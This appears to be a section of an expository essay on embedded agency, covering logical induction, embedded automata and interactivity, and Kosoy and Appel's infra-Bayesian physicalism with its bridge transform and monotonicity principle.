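An agent can also store its own source code without needing a copy inside the copy, and so on forever. The trick is called quining, and it works in English too:

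> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself.

A small agent can't store an arbitrary state of a larger world. A patch of 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible configurations, and a region of 10,000 cells has $2^{10{,}000}$, so the patch can't have a different configuration for each state of the region.

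Computing what a description implies is harder still. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that predictions further ahead depend on larger parts of the grid. A cell's colour after two steps depends on a 5×5 block, and its colour after $k$ steps depends on $(2k+1)^2$ cells. To predict one cell 100 steps ahead, the patch may need the colours of 40,401 cells, and it has to finish the calculation before the grid has taken those steps.

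Some predictions would fail even if the agent had unlimited memory and time, as in matching pennies. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road, whose builders read the map and deliberately build something different from what it shows.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions and still work out only roughly what follows from them. People manage by thinking about tables and chairs instead of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probability theory doesn't explain well when to switch to a more detailed model, or what to do when two models contradict each other.

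### Prediction without a true hypothesis

If all of an agent's hypotheses are simplifications, the true world isn't among them and realizability fails. One guarantee survives. Suppose the agent gives hypothesis $h$ a prior weight $\pi(h)$, and $h$ gives the observations $e$ a probability $h(e)$. The agent's own probability for $e$ is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. Taking logarithms gives

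$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The agent's total loss, measured in bits, is higher when it gave lower probabilities to what happened. However long the agent goes on predicting, its loss can exceed that of a hypothesis $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ is the weight $h$ starts with. If that weight is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, each with a prior weight of 1/2. In one, heads comes up 70% of the time, and in the other, 30%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the first hypothesis has a total loss of 100.4 bits and the second 124.8. The agent's loss is 101.4 bits, 1 bit more than that of the better hypothesis.

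This guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, the agent will typically be more than 1,000 bits behind someone who always predicted 50%.

Its beliefs also never settle. Whenever heads is ahead by ten, the agent favours the 70% hypothesis by nearly 4,800 to 1, and whenever tails is ahead by ten, it favours the other hypothesis by the same odds. A fair coin produces both situations infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching between two false hypotheses. It is badly calibrated, since the events it calls 70% likely happen half the time, and its estimate of the coin's bias is wrong even when it is nearly certain.

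The agent may get causes wrong too. Suppose it notices that a barometer falls before it rains, and its only hypotheses are that the barometer causes the rain or that the two are unrelated. It will become confident in the first because it can't consider air pressure. It will then predict rain quite well, but it may try to end a drought by pushing the needle down.

This is partly why guarantees about prediction don't carry over to action. The bound covers only the observations the agent receives, not what would have followed from actions it never took. A loss of a few bits can also be fatal if the agent makes its one bad prediction at the edge of a cliff.

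Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI doesn't necessarily assume that the world is computable, since its predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor in any world. But the known results about how well it acts do assume realizability. One of these, an asymptotic result for a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, covers only environments that behave like some Turing machine with access to random bits.

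### Not knowing what follows from what you know

The bound also assumes that the agent knows $h(e)$, the probability that each hypothesis $h$ assigns to what the agent saw. If $h$ is a physical theory too complicated for the agent to work through, the agent doesn't know how much a correct prediction should raise its confidence in $h$.

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Uncertainty about those consequences is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from uncertainty about facts we haven't observed, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of the output because someone chose the input with a coin toss we didn't see, and reasoning can't tell us how the coin landed. We might also know the input but not have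 worked out the output, perhaps because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. In that case our uncertainty is logical, and we could remove it by reasoning.

A perfect Bayesian can't have the second kind of uncertainty. If $A$ implies $B$, the laws of probability require $B$ to be at least as likely as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, it follows from $1+1=2$, as it does from anything else. So the Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as it is that $1+1=2$. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

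Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this problem by starting with imperfect probabilities for mathematical statements and updating them whenever it proves something. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis about mathematics, and the beliefs of an agent that starts from one can swing back and forth as it learns more theorems, much like those of the agent watching the coin.

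### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the usual laws of probability with a weaker requirement, the logical induction criterion. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day $n$, a share in the sentence $\varphi$ costs $P_n(\varphi)$, somewhere between 0 and 1 dollar, and it is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\dots$

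A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. Each strategy looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Let $H_n$ be everything the trader has after $n$ days, including its cash or debts, and let $W(H_n)$ be what this is worth if $W$ is the correct assignment of true and false to every sentence. The trader exploits the market if the set

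$$\{\,W(H_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ is consistent with }D_n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed amount and there is no ceiling on what it might gain. "Consistent" here means only that $W$ respects simple rules for words like "and" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

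Suppose a share of $\varphi$ always costs 40 cents and a share of "not $\varphi$" always costs 50. A trader can buy one of each every day for 90 cents. One of the two must be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 10 cents a day without knowing what $\varphi$ means. A logical inductor can't leave this opportunity open forever.

The trader doesn't have to collect any winnings. Suppose nobody ever disproves $\varphi$, but its price falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit, and all of them might still pay out. So the price of a sentence that the theory can't disprove never approaches zero.

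A similar argument applies to the coin if we replace the tosses with a mathematical sequence, such as whether each digit of π is odd. Suppose half the digits are odd and no quick calculation can find a pattern in them. If the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents for "the next digit is odd", a trader who buys at that price makes an average of 20 cents a share. The trader limits its risk by holding no more than one share in total whose outcome is still unknown. The reasoner's price must therefore eventually be about 50 cents.

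Traders must respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a small change in what they buy. This requirement deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. A continuous trader that goes from buying to selling must have a price in between at which it does neither, whereas a trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would have no such price. The inductor's prices for a sequence of sentences like this converge to 50 cents, which is close to how a reflective oracle answers a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

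Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day finds prices at which it makes almost no profit whatever turns out to be true. They also prove that any logical inductor has these properties, among others:

- Its price for each sentence converges. Otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high.
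- In the limit, its prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program lists theorems one after another, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches a dollar, even if the proofs appear much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures.
- In the limit, it gives any string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

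The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The algorithm has the first twelve, although its designers aimed directly at only two, computability and resistance to exploitation. One property it lacks is becoming certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it. No computable method can do this and also be consistent in the limit.

This is a precise problem with a proved solution. The solution also restores some of what a Bayesian loses without realizability, including convergence and a form of calibration, but only for questions about mathematics and computation. Its main weakness is that nearly all the results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal", and no computable formula bounds how long its beliefs take to become good.

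### Why good prices don't tell an agent what to do

A logical inductor doesn't choose anything, including which questions to work on. So an agent that needs to know one fact about a bridge before crossing it can't direct the inductor's computation toward that fact.

If we add a rule for choosing actions to the inductor, the five-and-ten problem returns. Suppose the agent learns that it always takes the five. Bets on what the ten would have been worth are called off whenever the agent doesn't take it, so traders that value the ten correctly may have no way to profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, says it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about logically impossible situations. An agent that can prove it won't take the ten needs such beliefs to evaluate that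 option.

A logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own prices, so it is embedded in one sense. But the logical induction criterion doesn't place the inductor in a physical world where it could be damaged or run out of electricity.

### An agent simulated by its environment

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues begin with the physical world instead. They define a universal-local environment as one whose rule can simulate any algorithm and works the same way everywhere, with each location affected only by a finite neighbourhood. An embedded automaton consists of three finite regions of such an environment, one for input ($X$), one for output ($Y$) and one for internal state ($\Theta$). The environment's rule carries out the automaton's two functions, one that updates the internal state and one that produces the output.

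An agent smaller than the world it models is limited by its size, without anyone having to set a limit. If its internal state is ten cells in the Game of Life, it has 1,024 possible states. With an unchanging input, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 updates, so there are patterns it can never produce. The agent also can't be arbitrarily small, and the environment may need several steps to simulate one step of the agent.

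Lewandowski and colleagues intend their score, interactivity, to reward continued adaptation. Let $b_{0:t-1}$ be the agent's past inputs and outputs, and $b_{t:t+T-1}$ the next $T$ of them. Its interactivity is

$$K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest one that does so when given $y$. An agent that always outputs 0 scores about zero because its future is simple. An agent whose next 1,000 outputs are random bits also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity, and argue that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

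The definition seems to give high scores to some agents that don't adapt in any interesting way. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop. Its next 1,000 outputs take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only a few bits given its past, so it scores nearly 1,000. The proof that agents must keep learning doesn't exclude this agent, because any change of internal state counts as learning there, and the agent's state changes as it tracks its place in the loop. Lewandowski and colleagues do call the claim that interactivity measures adaptability "speculative and philosophical".

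Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so their experiments use a substitute based on prediction errors. The agent has a policy, which chooses actions, and a predictor, which learns to forecast them. The researchers run the policy ten steps ahead with two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's squared errors minus the learning copy's, so the policy scores well when the predictor can't yet forecast its actions but can quickly learn to. Under this measure, a loop could stop scoring once the predictor had learned it.

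Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy in experiments where the agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Deep linear networks have several layers but can compute only linear functions, while ReLU networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, which normally makes them much more capable. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks kept scoring, with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot but made the scores less steady.

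These results are better evidence about training methods than about embedded agents. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that unstable training may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The agents also had no outside world, so the experiments didn't test how a small agent copes with a large world.

### Do the limits belong in the problem?

Lewandowski and colleagues argue against adding a separate cap on memory or computation to the problem, because these caps can be arbitrary and hard to enforce. In their setting, as in Orseau and Ring's, the limits follow from the agent being part of the world. A more traditional approach is to describe ideal behaviour without limits and leave engineers to approximate it.

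Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* disagreed about whether this approach can help embedded agents. One objected that ideal theories usually recommend searching a whole set of practical strategies for the best one, although that search is not itself a practical strategy. Logical induction, for example, competes with every polynomial-time trader but may take longer than polynomial time to do so. On this view, a strong chess player doesn't even approximately follow the rule "consult every possible chess player and weight their advice by past results", although the moves might be similar.

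Another commenter replied that perfect chess requires searching every line of play to the end, which is impossible, but that searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning works well. The first commenter answered that the ideal doesn't explain why this works, because many procedures approach the same ideal and some are useless when cut short. The commenter compared these procedures to different series for π. Leibniz's series and John Machin's 1706 formula both give π exactly in the limit, but the first ten terms of Leibniz's series give 3.04, while Machin's formula gives 3.1416 with three terms from each of its two series.

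Demski and Garrabrant don't require an ideal agent to be runnable, but they add that removing a practical difficulty can make a model "too dissimilar from the phenomenon" it is supposed to explain. Whether an idealisation does this seems the right test, and the result varies across the parts of embedded agency. Two players can still have trouble predicting each other with unlimited computing power, so reflective oracles are a reasonable idealisation of that problem. But logical uncertainty disappears with unlimited computing power, so any statement of that problem has to include a limit on computing power.

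Garrabrant and colleagues place the important limit on the traders' computing time. If we restrict the traders further, we can build a faster but less capable inductor, and if we allow them more time, the inductor needs more too. Either way, the criterion doesn't rule out exploitation by traders that exceed the limit. An embedded agent may well meet such traders, because its world is also big enough to contain agents that can think for longer.

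## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of agents that have beliefs about computations, as logical inductors do, but are also part of a physical world, which logical inductors are not. Lewandowski and colleagues' automata are part of a world too, but they needn't have beliefs about it. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, each hypothesis covers both physical states and the results of computations, and an agent locates itself in a world by working out whether its own program is running there. They offered this as a formal theory of naturalized induction, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner, for which Soares had not found a formula.

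### From physics to experience

Physicists prefer simple theories, but those theories describe things like quantum fields, not what an observer will see. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that the laws of physics alone are therefore useless to an agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses have to predict its percepts. The agent also needs rules for finding its camera among the fields and turning their states into pixels. Rob Bensinger called such rules bridging hypotheses in 2013, and Kosoy calls them bridge rules. They are long and ugly, and may well take more bits to write down than the laws do.

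Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits can matter. Solomonoff induction makes only about that many bits' worth of mistakes before it has learned them, but other kinds of learning can be much slower. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of $n$ binary digits. It may need about a thousand attempts if $n$ is 10 and about a million if $n$ is 20, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords.

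They also think that bridge rules distort what the agent believes. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. One silly theory is that ordinary physics holds except that the fine-structure constant changes when every pixel goes black. AIXI can describe this exception in few bits, because "every pixel is black" is a simple statement about its percepts. If the exception takes 10 bits, the theory has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent saw before the towel is evidence against it. Stating the same exception in terms of fields would take far more bits, because we would have to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe.

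An agent of this kind can't make sense of its own origins either. Evolution is a good theory partly because it explains why we exist, but AIXI's hypotheses begin with its first percept and assume that it exists. Kosoy and Appel also worry that someone in another universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and make the simulation's bridge rules unusually short. The agent might then become confident that it was in the simulation and act to please whoever was running it.

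### Sets of probabilities

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory came first, as a way for agents to learn without realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent finds the worst expected result of each choice across the distributions in the set, then picks the choice whose worst expected result is best. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for uncertainty that can't be given a single probability, and they had studied this decision rule long before Kosoy and Appel combined it with the theory of learning agents.

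The agent described earlier watched a fair coin but could only imagine coins with a 70% or a 30% chance of heads. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead use the single hypothesis that each toss has some chance of heads between 30% and 70%. The fair coin fits this hypothesis, so the agent has no reason to swing between two false beliefs. If it can bet on heads to win a dollar, it values the bet at 30 cents, the least the bet could be worth on average if the hypothesis is true. This makes the agent cautious. It prefers a certain 40 cents to the bet, even though the bet is worth 50 cents on average with a fair coin.

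Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits where the even-numbered ones follow a pattern and the odd-numbered ones don't match anything in the agent's prior. An ordinary Bayesian may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because it also judges its hypotheses by how well they predict the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian can have a hypothesis that describes the even bits and leaves the odd bits unspecified.

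This suits embedded agents, since an agent that can't hold a full description of the world can still hold a true partial one. The agent also uses ordinary probabilities, in a prior that weights its hypotheses, and it considers the worst case only within each hypothesis.

### Computations and physical states

Kosoy and Appel begin with a finite list of programs, $R$, and a finite set of possible outputs, $\Sigma$. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list. In one universe, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, and in another it outputs 42. The set of all universes is $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$. Only one of them is right, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which. Programs that never halt are also assigned an output, which does no harm because the agent will never see evidence against it.

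The second ingredient is a set $\Phi$ of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is then a set of joint beliefs about both. Its members are contributions, which are like probability distributions over pairs $(y,x)$ from $\Gamma\times\Phi$, except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The set must be closed and convex, so it includes the average of any two members. It must also include every contribution that we can get from a member by lowering some of its probabilities, and at least one member must add up to 1. The expected loss under $\Theta$ is the largest that any member gives:

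$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{(y,x)}\theta(y,x)\,L(y,x)$$

The joint beliefs connect mathematics to physics. For example, someone who types a sum into a working calculator is unsure of the answer and of which digits will light up, but she is sure that the digits will match the answer. The agent starts with a prior over many possible connections like this, so nobody has to tell it in advance which physical objects are computers.

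### The bridge transform

To find itself in a world, the agent has to know which programs that world runs. Kosoy and Appel propose that a world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform formalizes this criterion.

It adds a third item to each pair, the set $\alpha$ of computational universes that nothing in the physical world rules out. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every universe in $\alpha$, then the physical world determines that product and the program that computes it is running. If $\alpha$ contains one universe where the product is 63 and another where it is 42, nothing physical depends on which is right. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 follow-up, explains that this second case would require that nobody had ever worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

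Write $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ for the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ where $y$ is in $\alpha$. A contribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if and only if:

1. $\theta$ gives positive probability only to triples where $y\in\alpha$.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, $\;\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\,\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta$.

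We read the second condition from right to left. First, $s$ replaces each computational universe $y$ with $s(y)$, leaving $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Then $\chi$ deletes any triple whose new universe is outside $\alpha$. Finally, we drop $\alpha$ from the remaining triples. The result must be a belief that the original hypothesis allows. So if we claim that the physical world doesn't settle some mathematical question, we must be able to change the answer without contradicting the hypothesis.

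The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is on or off. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Under the first hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, so the possible pairs are (0, off) and (1, on). Under the second, the lamp stays off whatever the output is, so the possible pairs are (0, off) and (1, off).

Take the first hypothesis and suppose that the lamp is on, the output is 1 and the program isn't running, so that $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. The test lets us change the output to 0 while the lamp stays on. But the hypothesis doesn't allow (0, on), so this triple fails. Under the second hypothesis, the lamp is off and we can change the output either way without leaving the allowed pairs. The full results are:

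| Output | $\alpha$ | Lamp copies the output | Lamp ignores the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} (running) | allowed, lamp off | allowed, lamp off |
| 1 | {1} (running) | allowed, lamp on | allowed, lamp off |
| 0 or 1 | {0, 1} (not running) | impossible | allowed, lamp off |

So the program is definitely running if the lamp copies it. If the lamp ignores it, the transform leaves open whether the program is running, since the last column allows both possibilities. This asymmetry causes most of the theory's trouble later.

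The transform also handles unreliable lamps. Suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 20% chance of being on and at least a 10% chance of being off. Together these make an overlap of 30%, which could come from a lamp that ignores the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most this overlap, so here the program runs with a probability of at least 70%.

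When there are several hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel transform each one separately and then average the results using the prior's weights, because averaging first can lose information. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to copy the output or to show its opposite. Under either wiring, the lamp's state determines the output, so the program is running. But if we first averaged the two hypotheses and lost track of which wiring went with which state, we could infer nothing about the output from a lit lamp.

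### Why ordinary probabilities don't work here

Kosoy explains that the theory needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses because with ordinary Bayesian ones the transform degenerates and more or less every program counts as running. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. The same thing happens with the lamp. If the agent is certain that the program outputs 1 and that the lamp stays off regardless, the only allowed pair is (1, off). To count the program as not running, we would have to be able to change its output to 0, but (0, off) isn't allowed. The program therefore counts as running, even though nothing in the room depends on it.

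Ordinary probabilistic uncertainty hardly helps. If the hypothesis fixes the probability of each output at 50%, we can choose the function $s$ that turns every 0 into a 1. The output is then 1 with certainty, which contradicts the hypothesis, so any contribution that adds up to 1 must again count the program as running. Knightian uncertainty passes the test because it allows every probability from 0 to 1.

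The same agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. To evaluate an action, it keeps only the contributions in which its program outputs that action. It doesn't scale them back up to 1, so the missing probability counts as no loss. The earlier agent, for example, gave 98% to taking the five-dollar note and getting 5, 1.5% to taking the ten and getting 0, and 0.5% to taking the ten and getting 10. For simplicity, suppose the loss depends directly on the money, with 0 for ten dollars, 0.5 for five and 1 for nothing. Taking the five then has an expected loss of $0.98\times0.5=0.49$, while taking the ten has only $0.015\times1=0.015$.

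So the agent takes the ten, but for a bad reason. Any action it was sure it wouldn't take, including drinking poison, would look nearly perfect to it.

### Finding oneself and choosing

A program can obtain its own source code by quining, so Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent knows its code, $G$. The program $G$ takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. If a world runs $G$ on a history $h$, the agent exists in that world and has experienced $h$.

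Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that might find itself in a red room, where it would raise either its left or its right hand. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent compares how the world would be if $G$, given a red room as input, returned "left" with how it would be if $G$ returned "right". If the physical world differs between the two cases, something in it is running $G$ on a red room. The hypothesis doesn't need a separate bridge rule to specify where the camera is.

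The number of copies of the agent that a world runs makes no difference in the theory. Kosoy argues that this number isn't well defined anyway. Two servers in different rooms seem to be running two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on one server that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, or on one with thicker wires. A world can run the agent on two different inputs, such as a red room and a green room, but the theory treats running it twice on the same input as no different from running it once.

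The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ in advance, for every history it might experience. With prior weights $\zeta_i$ for the hypotheses $\Theta_i$, the loss of a policy is:

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)=\sum_i\zeta_i\,\max\{\theta(L)\;:\;\theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i),\ \theta\text{ consistent with }\pi\}$$

A hypothesis under which the agent doesn't exist gives every policy the same loss, so that hypothesis doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. This is how a physicalist agent can favour theories that explain its existence. A hypothesis under which every possible experience happens somewhere usually has little effect either, because under it the agent's choices hardly change anything.

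In the five-and-ten problem, a sensible hypothesis leaves the action open, so the agent can take the five and get 5 or take the ten and get 10. The ten has a loss of 0 and the five a loss of 0.5, so the agent takes the ten. The calculation never divides by zero, and no hypothesis gains weight by predicting that the agent will take the five. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, both players run $G$, so changing its output changes both moves. If the hypothesis includes this fact, the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Before the physicalist theory appeared, Kosoy claimed in an interview with Filan (2021) that infra-Bayesianism formally solves a very large class of problems in which something predicts the agent.

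Infra-Bayesian physicalism improves on Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, which needed someone to supply a separate program, $W_A$, for what would happen if they acted differently. It uses one object to describe both the world and what would follow from each action. But that object can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose that under a second hypothesis, taking the ten yields nothing. If that hypothesis has more than half the prior weight, the agent takes the five and never finds out what taking the ten would have yielded.

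Kosoy and Appel had to make one awkward adjustment to the idea of being "consistent with $\pi$". Someone could run $G$ with fake memories, and an agent that took this possibility seriously could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. So they hold the agent responsible for its action after a history only if the world also ran $G$ on every earlier part of that history and each remembered action is the one $G$ chose. They describe the definition as tentative, and it does seem too strict for damaged hardware. Wyeth's cleaning robot, whose circuits misfire in radioactive rooms, would remember an action that its program never chose. Read literally, the definition then treats everything the robot does as outside its control for as long as it remembers that action.

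### Diamonds as computations

The loss $L$ depends on which computational universe is correct and which facts about it the physical world settles, but not directly on the physical state. If it did, the agent would need rules for finding diamonds or paperclips in whatever physics turned out to be true, which would bring back the difficulties with bridge rules.

This gives Kosoy and Appel a way to state the preference that Soares couldn't, for as much diamond as possible. Someone first picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, perhaps ordinary chemistry. A history with plenty of diamond then counts as real if the world runs the computation that produces this history under the chosen theory. The agent can learn that the world is made of something else and still know what it wants. Kosoy and Appel work this out in detail for cellular automata, using gliders in the Game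 of Life as the example, but say they don't know how to extend it to theories of physics that involve chance.

The drawback is that the agent can't tell a diamond from a perfect simulation of one. Kosoy accepts this. Such an agent doesn't care whether a classical world is simulating a quantum one or the other way round, and she told Filan that some people may find this objectionable and others liberating. But a simulated diamond isn't a diamond in the ordinary sense, so the theory answers Soares's question only for people who agree that running the right computation is all there is to being a diamond.

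### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel raised the most serious objection themselves. In the lamp example, the agent could be certain that a program was running but never certain that it wasn't. This is deliberate, because any description of the world might leave out finer details, and those details might depend on more programs. Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode lots of suffering people without our knowing.

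An agent that plans for the worst case can't do anything about a program that might be running no matter what the agent does. The theory therefore requires $L$ to be monotonic, meaning that running more programs can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an agent is tortured in a red room and happy in a green one, and these are the only two experiences it can have. The first column of numbers below gives losses that a person might choose. If we put these numbers into the theory, it behaves exactly as if each had been replaced by the worst loss that could result from running the same programs and possibly more:

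| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent is now indifferent between torture and nothing, and it wouldn't give up anything to have the green room without the red one. The worst possible outcome is death for a selfish agent and the destruction of everything for an unselfish one. For the selfish agent, an extra copy of itself can never do harm. Most people, however, can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

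Kosoy and Appel offered several possible replies. People may not be physicalist agents, given how long it took us to stop thinking of human minds as special. The theory may be wrong. People who prefer death to some kinds of life may not be quite certain that death is the end, in which case their apparent preference is really a belief about what comes next. Or we could accept the principle, despite its strangeness. Kosoy and Appel also suggested that an artificial agent with a monotonic version of its user's preferences would usually do nearly what the user wanted, since it would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. None of these replies convincingly defends the principle as an account of what people want, and Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory in a review written a year or so later.

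*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the monotonicity principle. It defines a "conservative" bridge transform that starts from the contributions in which the physical world determines as little as the original transform allows. A program then runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason for it to. When the lamp ignores the program, the conservative transform leaves only the last row of the earlier table, so the program isn't running. With this change, agents can want a program not to run, and selfish agents no longer have to judge their lives by their best-off copy.

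The conservative transform loses a property of the original one, under which making a hypothesis more precise could only narrow down what might be running. Suppose an agent with the ignored lamp learns that the program's output is 1. Under the conservative transform, the program definitely wasn't running before the agent learned this, but definitely is afterwards, because the hypothesis no longer allows an output of 0. It is odd that whether a program runs should depend on what somebody knows. Kosoy and Appel reply to this sort of worry that the agent is itself part of the world, so once it has learned the output, something physical does depend on that output. They suggest only that there is "possibly" a sense in which the facts are objective.

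Kosoy also thinks the principle still contains some truth about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

### Traps and the cost of thinking

The original work contains no theorem showing that a physicalist agent learns to act well. Kosoy told Filan what a simple one might look like. If some experiment reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by running it, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

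In many possible worlds, no such experiment is available. Suppose one of two doors opens over a cliff, and the agent can find out which only by walking through one. Whichever door it chooses, it dies in one of the two possible worlds, although an agent that knew the answer would survive in both. Kosoy concludes that because of traps like this, agents can't in general learn which hypothesis about the physical world is true.

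Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning that avoids traps by requiring the agent to learn mathematics. The agent can do this by running calculations, and a mistaken calculation does no lasting damage as long as calculations have no side effects. If the agent learns enough mathematics, it can work out approximately what it should do given its prior about the physical world. She offers this as a candidate for the ultimate standard an agent should meet.

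The agent in this definition has three parts. A learner spends $\tau$ steps running programs on a simulator, then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the outside world. The learner has no contact with that world while it trains. Let $\mu^*$ be the learner's rule for what to do with each amount of training time, and $\Theta$ a hypothesis about mathematics. In simplified notation, the rule must satisfy:

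$$\frac1N\sum_{\tau<N}\mathrm{loss}_\tau(\mu^*)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{\tau<N}\Big[\min_\pi\,\mathrm{loss}_\tau(\pi)+e_\tau\,\epsilon(\Theta,N)\Big]$$

The left side is the agent's average expected loss if $\Theta$ is true, with a small allowance for randomised choices. On the right, $\mathrm{loss}_\tau(\pi)$ is the loss if the learner switched to the policy $\pi$ for training time $\tau$ and kept to its own rule for all shorter times. The factor $e_\tau$ is the highest probability, under $\Theta$ and the physical prior, that a copy of the agent exists that has followed the rule so far. The error $\epsilon$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. So with enough time to think, the agent must do nearly as well as the best policy for whichever mathematical hypothesis in its class is true, though it can still walk off the cliff if its prior about the doors is bad.

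By design, the definition leaves out the side effects of the learner's calculations, because an agent that had to consider them couldn't experiment freely. It therefore doesn't cover Soares's Heating Up game, where the calculation itself destroys the prizes. The omission is also in tension with the rest of the theory, in which running a computation can itself matter.

The amount of computation such an agent needs depends on its prior, as it does for ordinary learning agents. Kosoy told Filan that a Solomonoff-style prior makes the best policy uncomputable, that limiting the prior to short, fast programs makes the policy computable but only with an extreme amount of computation, and that a prior over small worlds with few states can make it easy to compute. For infra-Bayesian agents she had only preliminary results, and the general question was open.

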